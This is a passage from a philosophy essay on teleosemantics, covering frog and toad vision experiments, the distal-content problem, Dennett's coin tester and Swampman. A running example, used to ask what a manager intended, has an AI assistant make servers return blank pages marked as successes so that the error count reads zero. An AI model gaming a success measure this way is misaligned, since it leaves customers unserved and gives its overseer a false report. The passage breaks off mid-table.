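The frog became the standard example because of experiments by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They noted that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving, yet will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one. To find out what reaches the frog's brain, they recorded from single fibres of its optic nerve. They centred a 14-inch-wide aluminium hemisphere on the frog's eye and moved small objects over its inner surface with a magnet held against the outside.

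They found four kinds of fibre, three of which respond to sharp contrasts, moving edges and dimming. The fourth kind responds to small dark objects with curved edges, and the researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Each one covers a patch of the frog's view about 7 degrees wide. (The full moon takes up about half a degree.)

| What the experimenters did | Response of the fibre |
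|---|---|
| Moved a dark object, 3 degrees across or less, through the patch | yes |
| Moved an 8-degree dark square through it, edge first | none |
| Moved the same square through it, corner first | good |
| Moved an object lighter than the background | almost none |
| Waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers | none |
| Moved a fly-sized object, 1 degree across, over the photograph | excellent |
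| Fixed that object to the photograph and moved both | none |

The responses changed little when the experimenters made the light about 300 times dimmer. But a tenth of a second of complete darkness permanently ended a fibre's response to an object that was still there. The frogs lay still under a moist cloth throughout, so the recordings show what excites these fibres but not that they trigger the tongue.

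Karen Neander relies more on research on toads, much of it by the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, which did measure behaviour. In experiments described in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, researchers moved flat black shapes around a common toad at constant speed against a white background. They varied the shapes' dimensions and counted how often the toad turned towards each one in a given period, such as a minute. Toads prefer a stripe that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, to the same stripe moving broadside, and some cells in a visual centre of the toad's brain show a matching preference. Experience can partly change what toads recognise as prey, according to *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (2010), so Dretske's argument from changing cues may apply to them. Bergman says frogs can't learn new ways of telling prey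 from other things, apart from some simple habituation, so the argument is less likely to apply to them.

The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* explains that, in her 2017 book, Neander argues from this research that a toad snapping at prey represents something small, dark and moving. This description is shorthand. The frog's fibre responds to something with a curved edge that is darker than its background and moves relative to it, and the toad's response depends on which way a stripe is pointing. Anyone who thinks that the animal represents whatever sets off its detectors should probably include all these details in the content.

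### Why selection leaves several candidates

The table shows whether the frog's brain state, R, would be true under each of five candidate contents when various things trigger it. I count a poisonous fly as food because it contains nutrients.

| Candidate content of R | Healthy fly | Edible beetle | Poisonous fly | Airgun pellet | Image projected into the eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This pattern on the retina | true | true | true | true | true |
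| Small dark moving thing | true | true | true | true | false |
| Fly | true | false | true | false | false |
| Food | true | true | true | false | false |
| Non-poisonous food | true | true | false | false | false |

When the frog has made a mistake depends on which candidate its state represents, so a theory that doesn't determine which one it represents also doesn't determine what counts as misrepresentation.

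Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of several candidates a state represents. Suppose, unrealistically, that the flies in a frog's surroundings are the only small dark moving things there. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, snapping at small dark moving things helped them exactly as much, so we can describe the function of the frog's detector as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics hasn't explained content in naturalistic terms.

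The usual reply distinguishes the selection of a trait from selection for an effect. Natural selection spread hearts that thump, but it did so because they pump blood. Two properties that always occur together can likewise play different parts in explaining why a trait spread. Flies set off R because they are dark and moving, and those features affect the eye. Frogs that snapped at flies had more offspring because flies contain nutrients. Belonging to the biological order of flies, Diptera, explains neither fact, since the eye can't detect it and a beetle would feed the frog just as well.

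The reply answers Fodor's claim that selection can't distinguish between properties that always coincide, and it rules out "fly", strictly understood, as the content of the frog's state. It doesn't settle whether the content is "small dark moving thing" or "food", because both properties help explain the frog's success.

Neander used a different example to show that this difficulty is general. In her example, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture and so become healthier and more fertile. Every step helps to spread the new haemoglobin, so every step seems to belong to its function. The difficulty arises even when the properties involved don't always occur together. If half the specks in a pond were inedible, the frog would still have survived by responding to specks and by getting food.

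As Neander puts it, each step happens in order to bring about the next. The frog tracks specks in order to catch insects, and catches insects in order to eat. Neander calls candidate contents near the start of this sequence low content and those near the end high content. Low contents are close to what the animal can detect, and high contents are close to what makes its behaviour succeed.

### Neander's low content

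Neander thinks that the frog represents a small dark moving thing. Her theory, informational teleosemantics, is based on the functions that systems have to respond to things. A system responds to something when that thing causes the system to do something. If selection favoured a visual system because red things put it into a certain state, that state represents red. Selection favoured the frog's visual system because it responded to small dark moving things in this way. It has never responded to nutrients, because a fly's nutritional value doesn't affect the light that reaches the eye. Selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had, so on her theory the frog's visual state doesn't represent nutrients.

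On this account, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misrepresented anything. Neander thinks this is right, because the frog's visual system has done what selection favoured it for doing. She accepts that people often make mistakes when nothing in them has malfunctioned, but she attributes this to learning and inference, which the frog's hard-wired response doesn't involve. Frogs can still misrepresent things on her theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander also argues that low contents fit the science of vision, which holds that the brain represents the surface features of objects before the deeper properties that matter for survival.

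But the retinal pattern causes R too, and more directly than the speck does. To exclude it, Neander adds a second condition. If a system was selected for responding to one thing as a means of responding to another, its state represents the second thing. The visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to specks, and not the other way round, so R represents the speck.

Several philosophers doubt that this works, and Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the added condition fits Neander's basic idea. There is a tension between them. The basic idea bases content on what the visual system is sensitive to, which is most directly the retina. The added condition gives ends priority over means, and the frog responds to specks as a means of getting food. Neander can reply that the condition only compares things the system responds to, and food as such isn't one of them.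 This makes the theory consistent, but it remains unclear why ends should take priority over means only as far as the speck, rather than all the way to food.

In the case of smell, Neander's condition may instead pick out a cause that is too distant. The nose responds to rotten fruit by responding to the molecules the fruit releases into the air. The condition then implies that the state represents the fruit, although one might well think that we smell the odour. Schulte defends the theory's consistency but argues that it assigns the wrong contents in certain imaginary cases and perhaps in some actual cases of smell.

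Other critics object to the requirement that a state can represent a property only if the property helps cause the state. Green argued in 2017 that, under this requirement, nothing in vision represents movement. A state that seems to represent one thing moving from place to place would represent only that something is in the first place, then that something is in the second. Ganson points out that we judge distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it.

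### Schulte and perceptual constancy

Schulte's modified theory appeals to perceptual constancy, the ability to track a property while the stimulation it produces varies. doc.surf's *vision in toads*, an encyclopedia article, reports that toads judge an object's absolute size by estimating how far away it is. A beetle 1 centimetre long takes up about 5.7 degrees of a toad's view from 10 centimetres away, and about 1.4 degrees from 40 centimetres. If the toad goes into the same state both times, a content about the retinal image would have to list many image sizes, each paired with a cue to distance, whereas "about 1 centimetre long" is a single property. Schulte's rule that a state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes therefore favours the beetle's real size.

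I find this a more convincing answer to the distal-content problem than Neander's condition, because it relies on an ability that biologists can test for. Garson's complaint that the rule seems designed to give the right answer still applies. The rule also helps only where the animal has some form of constancy. The frog's "bug perceivers" adjust for the brightness of the light, but they seem to respond to how large something looks rather than how large it is. The 1-degree object in the experiment was just under an eighth of an inch across and 7 inches from the eye, and an object ten times as large at ten times the distance would have looked the same size. If the frog's brain doesn't correct for distance at a later stage, R may not represent anything as small.

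Constancy doesn't affect the choice between "small dark moving thing" and "food" either, because both are properties of the object in front of the animal, and both stay the same when the object moves further away.

### High content and how specific it becomes

Millikan bases R's content on how the frog uses R. The mechanism that controls the tongue has the function of getting food, and it has done this in the way that helped earlier frogs only when R occurred in the presence of food. So for Millikan, R means that there is frog food at that place and time, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Her account excludes the retinal pattern because light does not feed frogs.

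However, snapping at food doesn't always benefit a frog. If the fly carries an infection or a crow is standing nearby, catching the fly may be fatal. So the reasoning for saying that the frog represents food rather than a speck also seems to support saying that it represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Neander makes this objection about Millikan's own example, the male hoverfly. The females that explain why there are hoverflies today were caught by males, were fertile, and lived long enough to lay eggs that hatched into fertile offspring. On this reasoning, a male that chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat, misrepresents her.

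Millikan replies that R can't have such a specific content unless the frog's visual system can pick up information about the whole of it, and nothing that reaches the eye carries information about infections. Manolo Martínez answers that, in the sense of detection she needs, animals can generally detect such things. To see why this is plausible, suppose that 60 per cent of passing specks are food and 95 per cent of the food is uninfected. A speck then has a 57 per cent chance of being uninfected food, far higher than the chance of finding uninfected food at a random spot in the air. If raising the probability of food is enough for a speck to carry information about food, it carries information about uninfected food too. Millikan could require more than a raised probability, but her requirement must not rule out plain food, which the frog's eye can't detect directly either.

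Paul Pietroski objects that high content can be too remote from anything the animal notices. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. While they are there, predators called snorf hunt in the valley. The climb saves the kimu's lives and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, their brain state means that there are no snorf around, although a kimu that saw a red flag in a crowd of snorf would run to it.

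Millikan accepts this result. She thinks that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since otherwise no animal could represent anything as nutritious. Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. But wanting to see something red is reason enough to climb a hill, just as people get up early to see the sunrise, and that desire also explains the kimu's behaviour with the flag.

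### Contents in the middle

Several philosophers look for a content between these extremes. David Papineau appeals to a trait's "specific function", the job it does on its own rather than in cooperation with other parts. A heart helps to get oxygen to the muscles, but it needs the lungs for that, so its specific function is to pump blood. Papineau holds that the specific function of the frog's tongue mechanism is to catch flying insects, since digesting them is the work of other organs, and so R means that there is a flying insect. Bergman objects that no other part of the frog ensures that the insects it catches aren't poisonous. Papineau therefore has no clear reason to say that the mechanism's job is to catch flying insects rather than non-poisonous flying insects.

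Nicholas Shea's theory replaces producers and consumers with conditions on a system's outcomes. An outcome must be robust, meaning that the system can produce it from different inputs and in different circumstances. A flower's closing barely qualifies if changes in either temperature or light can trigger it, and doesn't qualify if only changes in temperature can. Natural selection, learning or past contributions to survival must also have stabilised the outcome. Finally, the system's parts must have relations to its surroundings that the system can exploit, such as correlations with some feature of those surroundings. The theory suits brains whose parts are too interconnected to divide neatly into producers and consumers. But R correlates with both specks and food, and both correlations help the frog. Critics also wonder whether Shea's theory, which resembles Millikan's, shares its problem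 of overly specific contents. Shea has suggested that some contents may be indeterminate.

Nicholas Agar combines the candidates, so that R means "small dark moving frog food". This includes every property that helped to spread the detector, but it makes R false whenever any of them is missing. Martínez instead chooses whatever explains why the properties so often occur together. Flies are small, dark, mobile and nutritious because of the kind of animal they are, so R is about flies. Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory and extends it to states that aren't about natural kinds. Their approach has an advantage over Agar's because it gives a reason for grouping the properties. It works best when a single kind is responsible for them. If a frog eats flies, beetles and worms, something would have to determine how broad a kind R is about.

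### How often a content is true and what it is worth

Martínez also distinguishes low contents from high ones in terms of probability and fitness, the animal's expected reproductive success. Low content maximises the probability that R is true when it occurs, while high content maximises the average benefit the frog gets from R occurring when R is true.

Suppose a frog snaps 100 times. It catches a nutritious insect 54 times, gaining 10 units of fitness each time, and a poisonous insect 6 times, losing 20 units each time. It gets something inedible, such as a seed, 35 times and snaps at only a flicker of light 5 times, losing 1 unit on each of these 40 snaps.

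| Candidate content of R | Times true in 100 | Average gain when true |
|---|---|---|
| This pattern on the retina | 100 | 3.8 |
| Small dark moving thing | 95 | 4.1 |
| Food | 60 | 7.0 |
| Non-poisonous food | 54 | 10.0 |

The last column gives the frog's average net gain over the occasions when that content is true. For example, "food" is true on 60 occasions, on which the frog gains 540 units and loses 120, so the average is 420 divided by 60, or 7 units.

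If we choose the content that makes R true most often, R represents something at the retina. If we choose the content with the highest average value when true, we have to keep adding conditions, because any condition that excludes the less rewarding catches raises the average. Combining the two measures gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how we combine them. Multiplying them gives the total gain from true occurrences, which is largest for a content that is true exactly when snapping benefits the frog. This is the overly specific content again. If we instead require R to be true at least nine times in ten and choose the most valuable content that qualifies, we get "small dark moving thing". The frog's evolutionary history fixes the numbers in the table, but I can't see that it favours one of these rules over the other.

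### Bergman's bounded indeterminacy

Bergman concludes that no rule is the right one and that R is indeterminate. He distinguishes this from the indeterminacy in Kripke's sceptical problem about addition, where past behaviour seems to allow any future answer. If content were indeterminate in that way, nothing would mean anything. But the frog's state has a limited range of candidate contents, from low to high, and nobody thinks it means "airgun pellet" or "distant helicopter".

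In 2021 Bergman compared this indeterminacy with vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but "bald" is still a useful word, and it doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Bergman imagines a sentence that is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". A talking frog that heard the sentence would still know where to aim.

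He admitted that the comparison isn't perfect. Everyone agrees that a man with no hair is bald, but there may be no single candidate content that, if it held, would lead everyone to agree that R is true. The low content can hold when the high one doesn't, as with a pellet. In some animals the high content can hold without the low one, for example if a pale insect somehow sets off a detector for dark things.

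Bergman's main evidence is that theorists disagree even about which answer a good theory should give. Some think content should make sense of what an animal does, which favours "food". Others think it should reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours "small dark moving thing". Each side can call the other's answer implausible, and no neutral test settles the matter. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that both sides are describing something real. On his view, the frog's history gives R several standards to meet, and the theorists disagree only about which of them to call its content. He proposes that R has all of these contents, so anyone who mentions only one has left something out. On Davidson's view, by contrast, each acceptable interpretation describes a person completely.

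Disagreement alone is weak evidence for indeterminacy. Philosophers disagree about many questions that have answers, sometimes because the questions are hard and sometimes because they want different things from a theory. Bergman's stronger argument is that all sides accept the same facts about the frog's history, and that calling one of its standards "the content" adds nothing to them. A critic who thinks there is a further fact should be able to say what it would explain.

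In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) no longer uses the comparison with vagueness to support his view. A theory like Millikan's assigns R a definite set of candidate contents, whereas a vague word seems to have no sharp limits, even on the ways it could be made precise. We expect a content to set a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour, and be something the state indicates. Bergman now argues that several contents together can meet these expectations. "Speck" better captures what R indicates and "insect" makes better sense of behaviour, so the whole set gives a fuller account of R than either would alone. R can then be correct in one respect and incorrect in another.

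One drawback is that Bergman has to deny that being correct is the same as being true, while most philosophers think a belief is simply true or false. He also leaves open what to do about the retinal pattern. The simple version of teleosemantics he discusses counts the pattern as one of R's contents, which almost everyone finds implausible. He could accept that result or adopt a narrower theory that excludes the pattern. A narrower theory would need an answer to the distal-content problem, so his view doesn't make Schulte's work on constancy unnecessary.

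### The status page again

The manager's four candidates form a chain much like the frog's. She follows the number on the page to keep track of the log, follows the log to know about failed requests, and cares about failed requests because she wants customers served. "The page shows zero" is at the low end of the chain, and "customers are served" is at the high end.

The chain can also extend in both directions, down from the number on the page to a pattern of lit dots on her screen, and up from "customers are served" to customers who pay, whose payments clear, and who don't send the goods back. A theory that favours what she can detect has to explain why her intention isn't about the dots, and one that favours what makes her actions worthwhile has to explain why the assistant hasn't failed her when a customer returns a pair of shoes.

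The case of the doctored page is like that of the pellet, since the low content holds and the high one doesn't. The case of the retrying browsers is like that of the pale insect, so the assistant has succeeded if the person's intention has the high content and failed if it has any of the other three. If Bergman's account of the frog applied to her, the assistant would have fulfilled her intention in one respect and not in others. His 2021 argument that human beliefs escape this kind of indeterminacy covers only descriptive states, not directive ones such as intentions.

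## Whether content can depend on history

The states of Dretske's jay, Millikan's hoverfly and Neander's frog all get their contents from past events. Dennett doubts that such events determine what anything is for. Other philosophers doubt that a thinker needs a past at all, because of Davidson's story about a man who forms by chance in a swamp.

### Dennett's coin machine

In 1987 Dennett described an American soft-drink machine whose coin tester enters a state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. It is natural to say that Q means "this is a U.S. quarter", and that the tester has made a mistake when a metal slug of the right size and weight produces Q. But physically, such slugs produce Q as reliably as quarters do. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who designed, built and use the machine want quarters.

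From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as U.S. quarters, so vending machines can't tell the two apart. Suppose the Pepsi franchise in Panama chooses an old American coin tester because it accepts quarter-balboas. Dennett says that from the first coin onwards, the tester's accepting state means "this is a quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the tester has changed.

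| Coin that produces the state | In the United States | In Panama, once the franchise has chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. quarter | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
| Metal slug | mistake | mistake |

If the tester had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance there would have had no meaning. Its acceptances would have acquired a new meaning only when somebody put the tester to use.

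Fodor and Dretske could accept all this about a machine, because its content is derived from people's purposes, but they think people are different. Suppose Jones wakes up on a planet where animals of another species look just like horses, and he sees one. On their view, there is a fact about whether he believes, wrongly, that it is a horse. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones as we treated the coin tester.

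Dennett supports this with a story about a robot. You want to live in the 25th century, so you build a robot to protect the capsule in which you will hibernate until 2401. The robot has to find energy, foresee dangers and bargain with other robots, so you let it form its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for you. If artefacts have only derived content, the robot's plans get all their meaning from your purposes. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, says that we are in the robot's position because natural selection built our bodies as machines for preserving genes, so if the robot's content is derived, ours is too.

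Our contents could derive from natural selection and still be definite, just as a stop sign derives a definite meaning from a convention. Natural selection also has no mind, so content that comes from it is not derived in the way the sign's is. Teleosemantic theorists can agree that our contents come from selection, and in 1987 Dennett counted Millikan as an ally on this point.

Dennett's account of functions threatens the idea that mental states have determinate content. We can ask an engineer what a coin tester is for, but evolved organs have no designer to ask. Biologists work out an organ's function by assuming that it is well designed and asking what it would be good for. Dennett's example is a visual mechanism, found in animals from fish to humans, that is especially sensitive to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature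 the main source of such patterns is another animal facing you. So a fish's detector might signal "symmetrical pattern", "something is looking at you", "predator", or "predator, mate or rival". Dennett holds that when several interpretations of a function are well supported, there is no fact about which is right. Since content depends on function, the fish's state then has no single content, and neither does a person's.

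### What the history settles

Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies, "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." We may never find out whether the fish's ancestors gained more from escaping predators or from noticing rivals, but there is a fact of the matter.

Dennett could grant that the births and deaths are facts and still deny that they amount to a function. Naming a function means saying what selection favoured an organ *for*, which he thinks we can do only by treating evolution as if it had reasons. He points out that such statements resemble statements about beliefs. George IV could wonder whether Scott wrote *Waverley* without wondering whether Scott was Scott, even though Scott was the author. Similarly, selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping, even though the same hearts did both.

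But ordinary causal explanations have this feature too. Millikan's red coat keeps her warm because of its fur lining, not its colour, and we can say so without treating the coat as having reasons. Similarly, she thinks biology needs talk of functions but not of nature's beliefs or reasoning. She adds that Davidson's kind of indeterminacy arises because an interpreter can make up for an odd reading of one state by changing the readings of others. Natural selection has no beliefs to reinterpret, so unclarity about one function doesn't spread to the rest.

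She also argues that the intentional stance relies on history. If you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it match the streets in part of Stockholm, you have reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you think the marks come from a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more of them only if something has made the creature sensible, and that must be natural selection or something that selection produced. This is a good reason to think that successful prediction depends on a history of design, but it doesn't show that the history gives each state one content.

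Millikan accepts that history sometimes fails to give a state a definite content. Selection may push a trait one way during ice ages and another way in the warm periods between them. A sensory state may have to carry slightly different information for two purposes, which makes its content equivocal. People's thoughts can be equivocal too. A woman who mistakes identical twins for one man has a single thought about two people. Millikan thinks a realist can allow all this, provided there is a definite fact about which states have definite contents.

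Her reply blocks the inference from "several interpretations are well supported" to "there is no fact", because the evidence that would decide between the interpretations may be lost. The reply doesn't help when we know the whole history and several effects contributed to selection. Suppose that 70 of every 100 extra offspring that fish had because of their symmetry detectors came from escaping predators, and 30 from noticing rivals. These numbers would be facts even without an interpreter. They still wouldn't determine whether the state means "predator" or "something is looking at you", and Dennett could say that the choice is up to us.

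### A man without a past

Davidson published his Swampman story in the same year as Dennett's essay. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, Swampman. In the passage that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reproduces, Swampman leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation. Davidson writes that "no one can tell the difference."

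Davidson thought Swampman differed from him because Swampman had never met Davidson's friends and so couldn't recognise them. He also couldn't see how Swampman's sounds could mean anything or how Swampman could have any thoughts. This is a surprising view for an interpretationist, since an interpreter who met Swampman would make as good sense of him as of Davidson. According to *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025), Christopher Boorse told an early version of the story in 1976 and Millikan told another in 1984.

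Suppose that lightning produces a replica of the manager at her desk, and it types her message about the error count. By Dennett's test of reliable prediction, the replica would have her intention at once. Fodor's theory comes close to the same result because it depends mainly on present laws. Dogs would trigger the symbol DOG in the replica as they do in her, and foxes would trigger it only because dogs do. Of Fodor's three conditions, only the requirement that dogs have caused some occurrences of DOG concerns the past, and the replica would meet it on seeing its first dog. Even before then, his theory wouldn't imply that the symbol had no content, since his conditions are only sufficient for content.

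On Dretske's theory the replica has no beliefs at first, because it has learned nothing. He told Dennett that an artefact might acquire underived content through learning but couldn't have it when it was created. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, takes a stricter view. She holds that a person's own development fixes what his thoughts refer to, but that the history of his species determines how it does so. The replica would lack that history however long it lived.

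| Theory | Contents when the replica appears | Contents after some months in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | the manager's | the same as hers would have been |
| Fodor | not guaranteed | contents for symbols that the right things have triggered |
| Dretske | none | contents for states that learning has given a job |
| Millikan | none | none |
| Neander | none | none for vision, since selection never shaped its eyes |
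| Shea | none | contents for states that feedback has shaped |

Many people find the "none" entries hard to believe. The replica would avoid furniture, answer email and perhaps get the shop repaired. If we explain the manager's success by saying she knew where the fault was, it seems arbitrary not to explain her replica's success the same way.

### How teleosemantic theorists reply

Neander replies in "Swampcow" by appealing to how scientists classify things. A biologist wouldn't count a chance replica of a cow as a cow, because membership of a species depends on descent, and Neander thinks philosophers shouldn't change that definition. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* reports that many philosophers regard this appeal as conclusive. But even if a chance replica of a person isn't human, it is hard to see why that should stop it from thinking, unless scientists also classify thoughts by descent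 or function, which critics of teleosemantics deny.

Millikan sees that the dispute might be merely verbal, so she tries to show why it matters. We can learn about all human beings by studying a few, because they come from a common stock and similar pressures have kept them alike. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson because they have the same inner structure. We can infer that Swampman will salivate at food only from what we know about Davidson. No general connection links being human with being a creature of the swamp, so she concludes that no single science covers both. This shows that Swampman and the rest of us don't form a scientific kind, but a psychologist who knew Davidson well could still predict everything Swampman did.

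Millikan's other argument goes further and applies to anyone who fixes reference by a thinker's current dispositions. Swampman's reacting to Davidson's wife isn't enough for him to be thinking of her, since one evening in the garden he may react the same way to her sister Elise. If we also consider how he would react to each of them in other possible situations, we have to say which situations count. In some of them Davidson's wife wears a disguise designed to fool him, or he has lost his glasses, or he is at a magicians' convention. Calling these abnormal doesn't help, because conditions are normal only for some kind of creature or some trained ability, and she argues that both depend on history. Fodor doesn't simply count reactions, but he needs a reason to ignore the situation in which dogs come to look like cats, so her challenge applies to him as well.

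In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau describes a blunter response, which is to accept that Swampman represents nothing and reject the intuition that he does, as biologists rejected the belief that whales were fish. His subtler defence is that teleosemantics is a claim about what representation turns out to be, like the chemists' claim that water is H₂O. Imagining Swampman doesn't refute it, just as imagining water with a different make-up doesn't refute the chemists' claim. Papineau admits that if a Swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false, because not everything that represents would have a history of selection.

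The admission has the odd consequence that whether the manager's intention gets its content from her history would depend on whether lightning had ever produced a thinking replica anywhere in the universe. Papineau answers a critic who calls the history incidental with an analogy to watches. He argues that we would gain nothing by defining a watch as anything portable that shows the time, whether or not someone made it for that purpose, because every actual watch has a maker and we understand its parts by asking what they are meant to do. This seems right about the practical value of studying history, but it doesn't show that history is what makes a state represent something.

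### Functions without a distant past

Some philosophers tie content to function but define function without reference to history. Boorse, as well as John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, defined an item's function by what it contributes to survival or some other benefit, now or in the future. On such a definition, the replica's heart and eyes have functions from the start. Papineau observes that functions of this sort can't explain why the items are there. Defenders of these definitions can answer that we can explain what a person does next without explaining how she came to have a mind.

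Another difficulty arises when an animal's circumstances change. If a keeper feeds a frog through a tube, snapping at flies no longer helps it survive, so the state that triggers the tongue might lose its function and its content. One could reply that only benefits in the frog's natural habitat count. But its natural habitat is presumably the one its ancestors lived in, so this reply makes content depend on history again.

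Success semantics, a theory that goes back to Frank Ramsey, holds that a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions based on it satisfy the person's desires. If a man sets his traps in a bay because he believes there are lobsters there, he will catch some if his belief is true. The theory doesn't rely on biological functions, so Swampman can have beliefs, but only if he already has desires with satisfaction conditions. Its supporters treat satisfaction conditions as a matter of common sense, or try to explain them by bodily or psychological equilibrium. We could use success semantics to work out what the manager believes about the servers given what she wants, but we were trying to find out what she wants, and the theory assumes an answer to that.

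Other theorists still require a history, but a shorter one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" theories, on which an item's function depends on recent selection. They were designed for cases such as the penguin's flippers, whose ancestral forms were selected for flight. These theories still give no functions to a replica with no ancestors. Justin Garson broadens the notion of selection to cover cases where some structures in a single brain persist and others don't, even if none of them makes copies. A brain could then acquire new functions within its own lifetime.

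Shea goes furthest in this direction while still requiring some history, because on his account learning or a contribution to survival can stabilise an outcome without natural selection. A review, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, mentions earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for earthworms. On this account, the replica would begin without content but soon acquire some. If it reaches for a cup, knocks it, and reaches more accurately the next time, the states that guide its hand begin to have a function. Shea can defend the initial gap by saying that content explains patterns of successful behaviour, and at first there is no such pattern to explain. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* similarly proposes that content requires a function-giving cause of a structure's *continued* presence, so a chance origin needn't rule content out.

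Learning to reach for a cup takes minutes, but an intention about customers would presumably need feedback that involved customers. The replica might represent the cup within hours and have no intentions about the shop for weeks, even while running it as well as the manager had. This result is easier to accept than Millikan's verdict, but it still implies that the replica's early messages would express nothing.

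### Two managers with the same present

On historical theories, two people with ordinary parents can also differ in what their thoughts refer to, even if they are physical replicas from the skin inwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleosemantic theorists generally accept that replicas can differ in this way. Philosophers who think that content depends on a person's social or physical surroundings accept it too.

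Imagine two managers, Ana and Bea, who are now alike in every respect, including their neurons, their memories and the shops they run. Ana got into the habit of tracking down errors years ago because customers stopped complaining whenever she did it. Bea got into the same habit because her employer praised her whenever the count of failed requests fell. Neither remembers this. If learning fixes what their thoughts of errors are about, Ana may intend that customers be served and Bea that no requests fail. Each sends an assistant the same message, and it makes the servers return blank pages marked as successes. If so, the assistant has fulfilled Bea's intention but not Ana's, although both would react in the same way if they found out.

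Memory unsurprisingly depends on the past, since only someone who has met a man can remember meeting him, however vivid another person's impression may be. It is stranger that an intention should depend on the past, because an intention concerns what is still to be done. Millikan, in *Proper Functions*, maintains that conscious intentions have functions that coincide with their contents, so if Ana's and Bea's intentions differed in function, the two would be aiming at different things. A critic will answer that this difference will never affect what either of them does. Dretske could reply that it explains why each of them came to chase errors in the first place, which facts about their present brains leave out.

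Ana could not discover the difference by reflection either. Millikan rejects "meaning rationalism", her name for the view that we have direct and secure knowledge of what we mean. Dennett agrees that a naturalist has to give it up. An assistant with a perfect record of Ana's present state, but no record of her past, would be no better able to discover the difference than she is.

Cases like this will be rare, because different pasts usually leave different memories and habits. But on a historical theory, these are only evidence of what fixed the content. The philosopher Cao points out that historical theories go against ordinary scientific practice, since they make representations depend on how a system came to be, while psychologists and neuroscientists posit representations freely. Lewis could also assign Ana and Bea different intentions, since his interpretationism gives their pasts some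 weight, but he could equally conclude that neither woman had a definite intention.

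## From simple representations to human intentions

Frogs, bees and hoverflies use the same few states repeatedly, much as their ancestors did, but a person can intend something nobody has intended before. In discussing states that guide action, supporters of function-based theories have written more about desire than about intention.

### Wanting and intending

Philosophers use the word "desire" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that they have applied it to craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches, having world conquest as a goal and wishing never to have been born. An intention is narrower, because it settles what a person will do. A man may want to spend Saturday painting the kitchen and also want to spend it at the beach. Once he intends to paint, he buys the paint and turns down a trip to the beach. If he knows that he has time for only one, he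 can't sensibly intend both.

An intention therefore affects a person's other plans as well as her movements, which gives a theorist more facts to work with. Suppose the shop's checkout button leads to a page that often fails. Removing the button would prevent the failed requests, but it would also prevent customers from buying anything. The manager can consistently plan to remove it if she intends only that no requests fail, but not if she intends that customers are served. The difference would show in her planning, provided she ever considered removing the button.

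### Dretske on what reinforces behaviour

For Dretske, a desire is a state that determines what will reinforce an animal's behaviour. If a thirsty rat gets water after pressing a lever, it becomes more likely to press the lever again. Water doesn't have this effect on a rat that isn't thirsty. On this account, thirst is a desire for water because it makes water reinforce the rat's behaviour. Dretske explains other desires as products of beliefs and simple desires. The rat may come to want to press the lever because it believes that pressing brings water.

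But experience can change what reinforces behaviour. Rats that have repeatedly seen a light come on before food will later learn to do things that turn on the light, even if it no longer comes with food. By the reinforcement test, these rats now want the light, though it matters to them only because of the food.

The number on the status page is like the light. For years a falling number has accompanied the end of trouble, so a zero relieves the manager and reinforces whatever she did to get it. A doctored zero would do the same until she found out, so the reinforcement depends on the page showing zero, whether or not the trouble has ended. Dretske's account therefore seems to favour the low content, "the page shows zero". He could answer that a doctored zero would lose its effect once she discovered the trick. But the effect would disappear because her beliefs about the page had changed,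 so this answer relies on her beliefs to fix what she wants.

### Papineau's theory and Schulte's criticism

Papineau begins with desires and uses them to explain beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect the desire has the biological purpose of producing. Some past process of selection, either natural selection or learning, favoured the ability to form the desire because the desire had that effect. In the case of learning, the effect was a reward for the person herself. He adapts success semantics for beliefs, taking their truth conditions from what would satisfy these desires.

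When a man goes to his fridge because of his hunger and a belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because food there would guarantee that he gets what he wants. But this result depends on what his hunger is a desire for, and hunger has a chain of useful effects, any of which could be what he desires.

| If his desire is that | then his belief is that |
|---|---|
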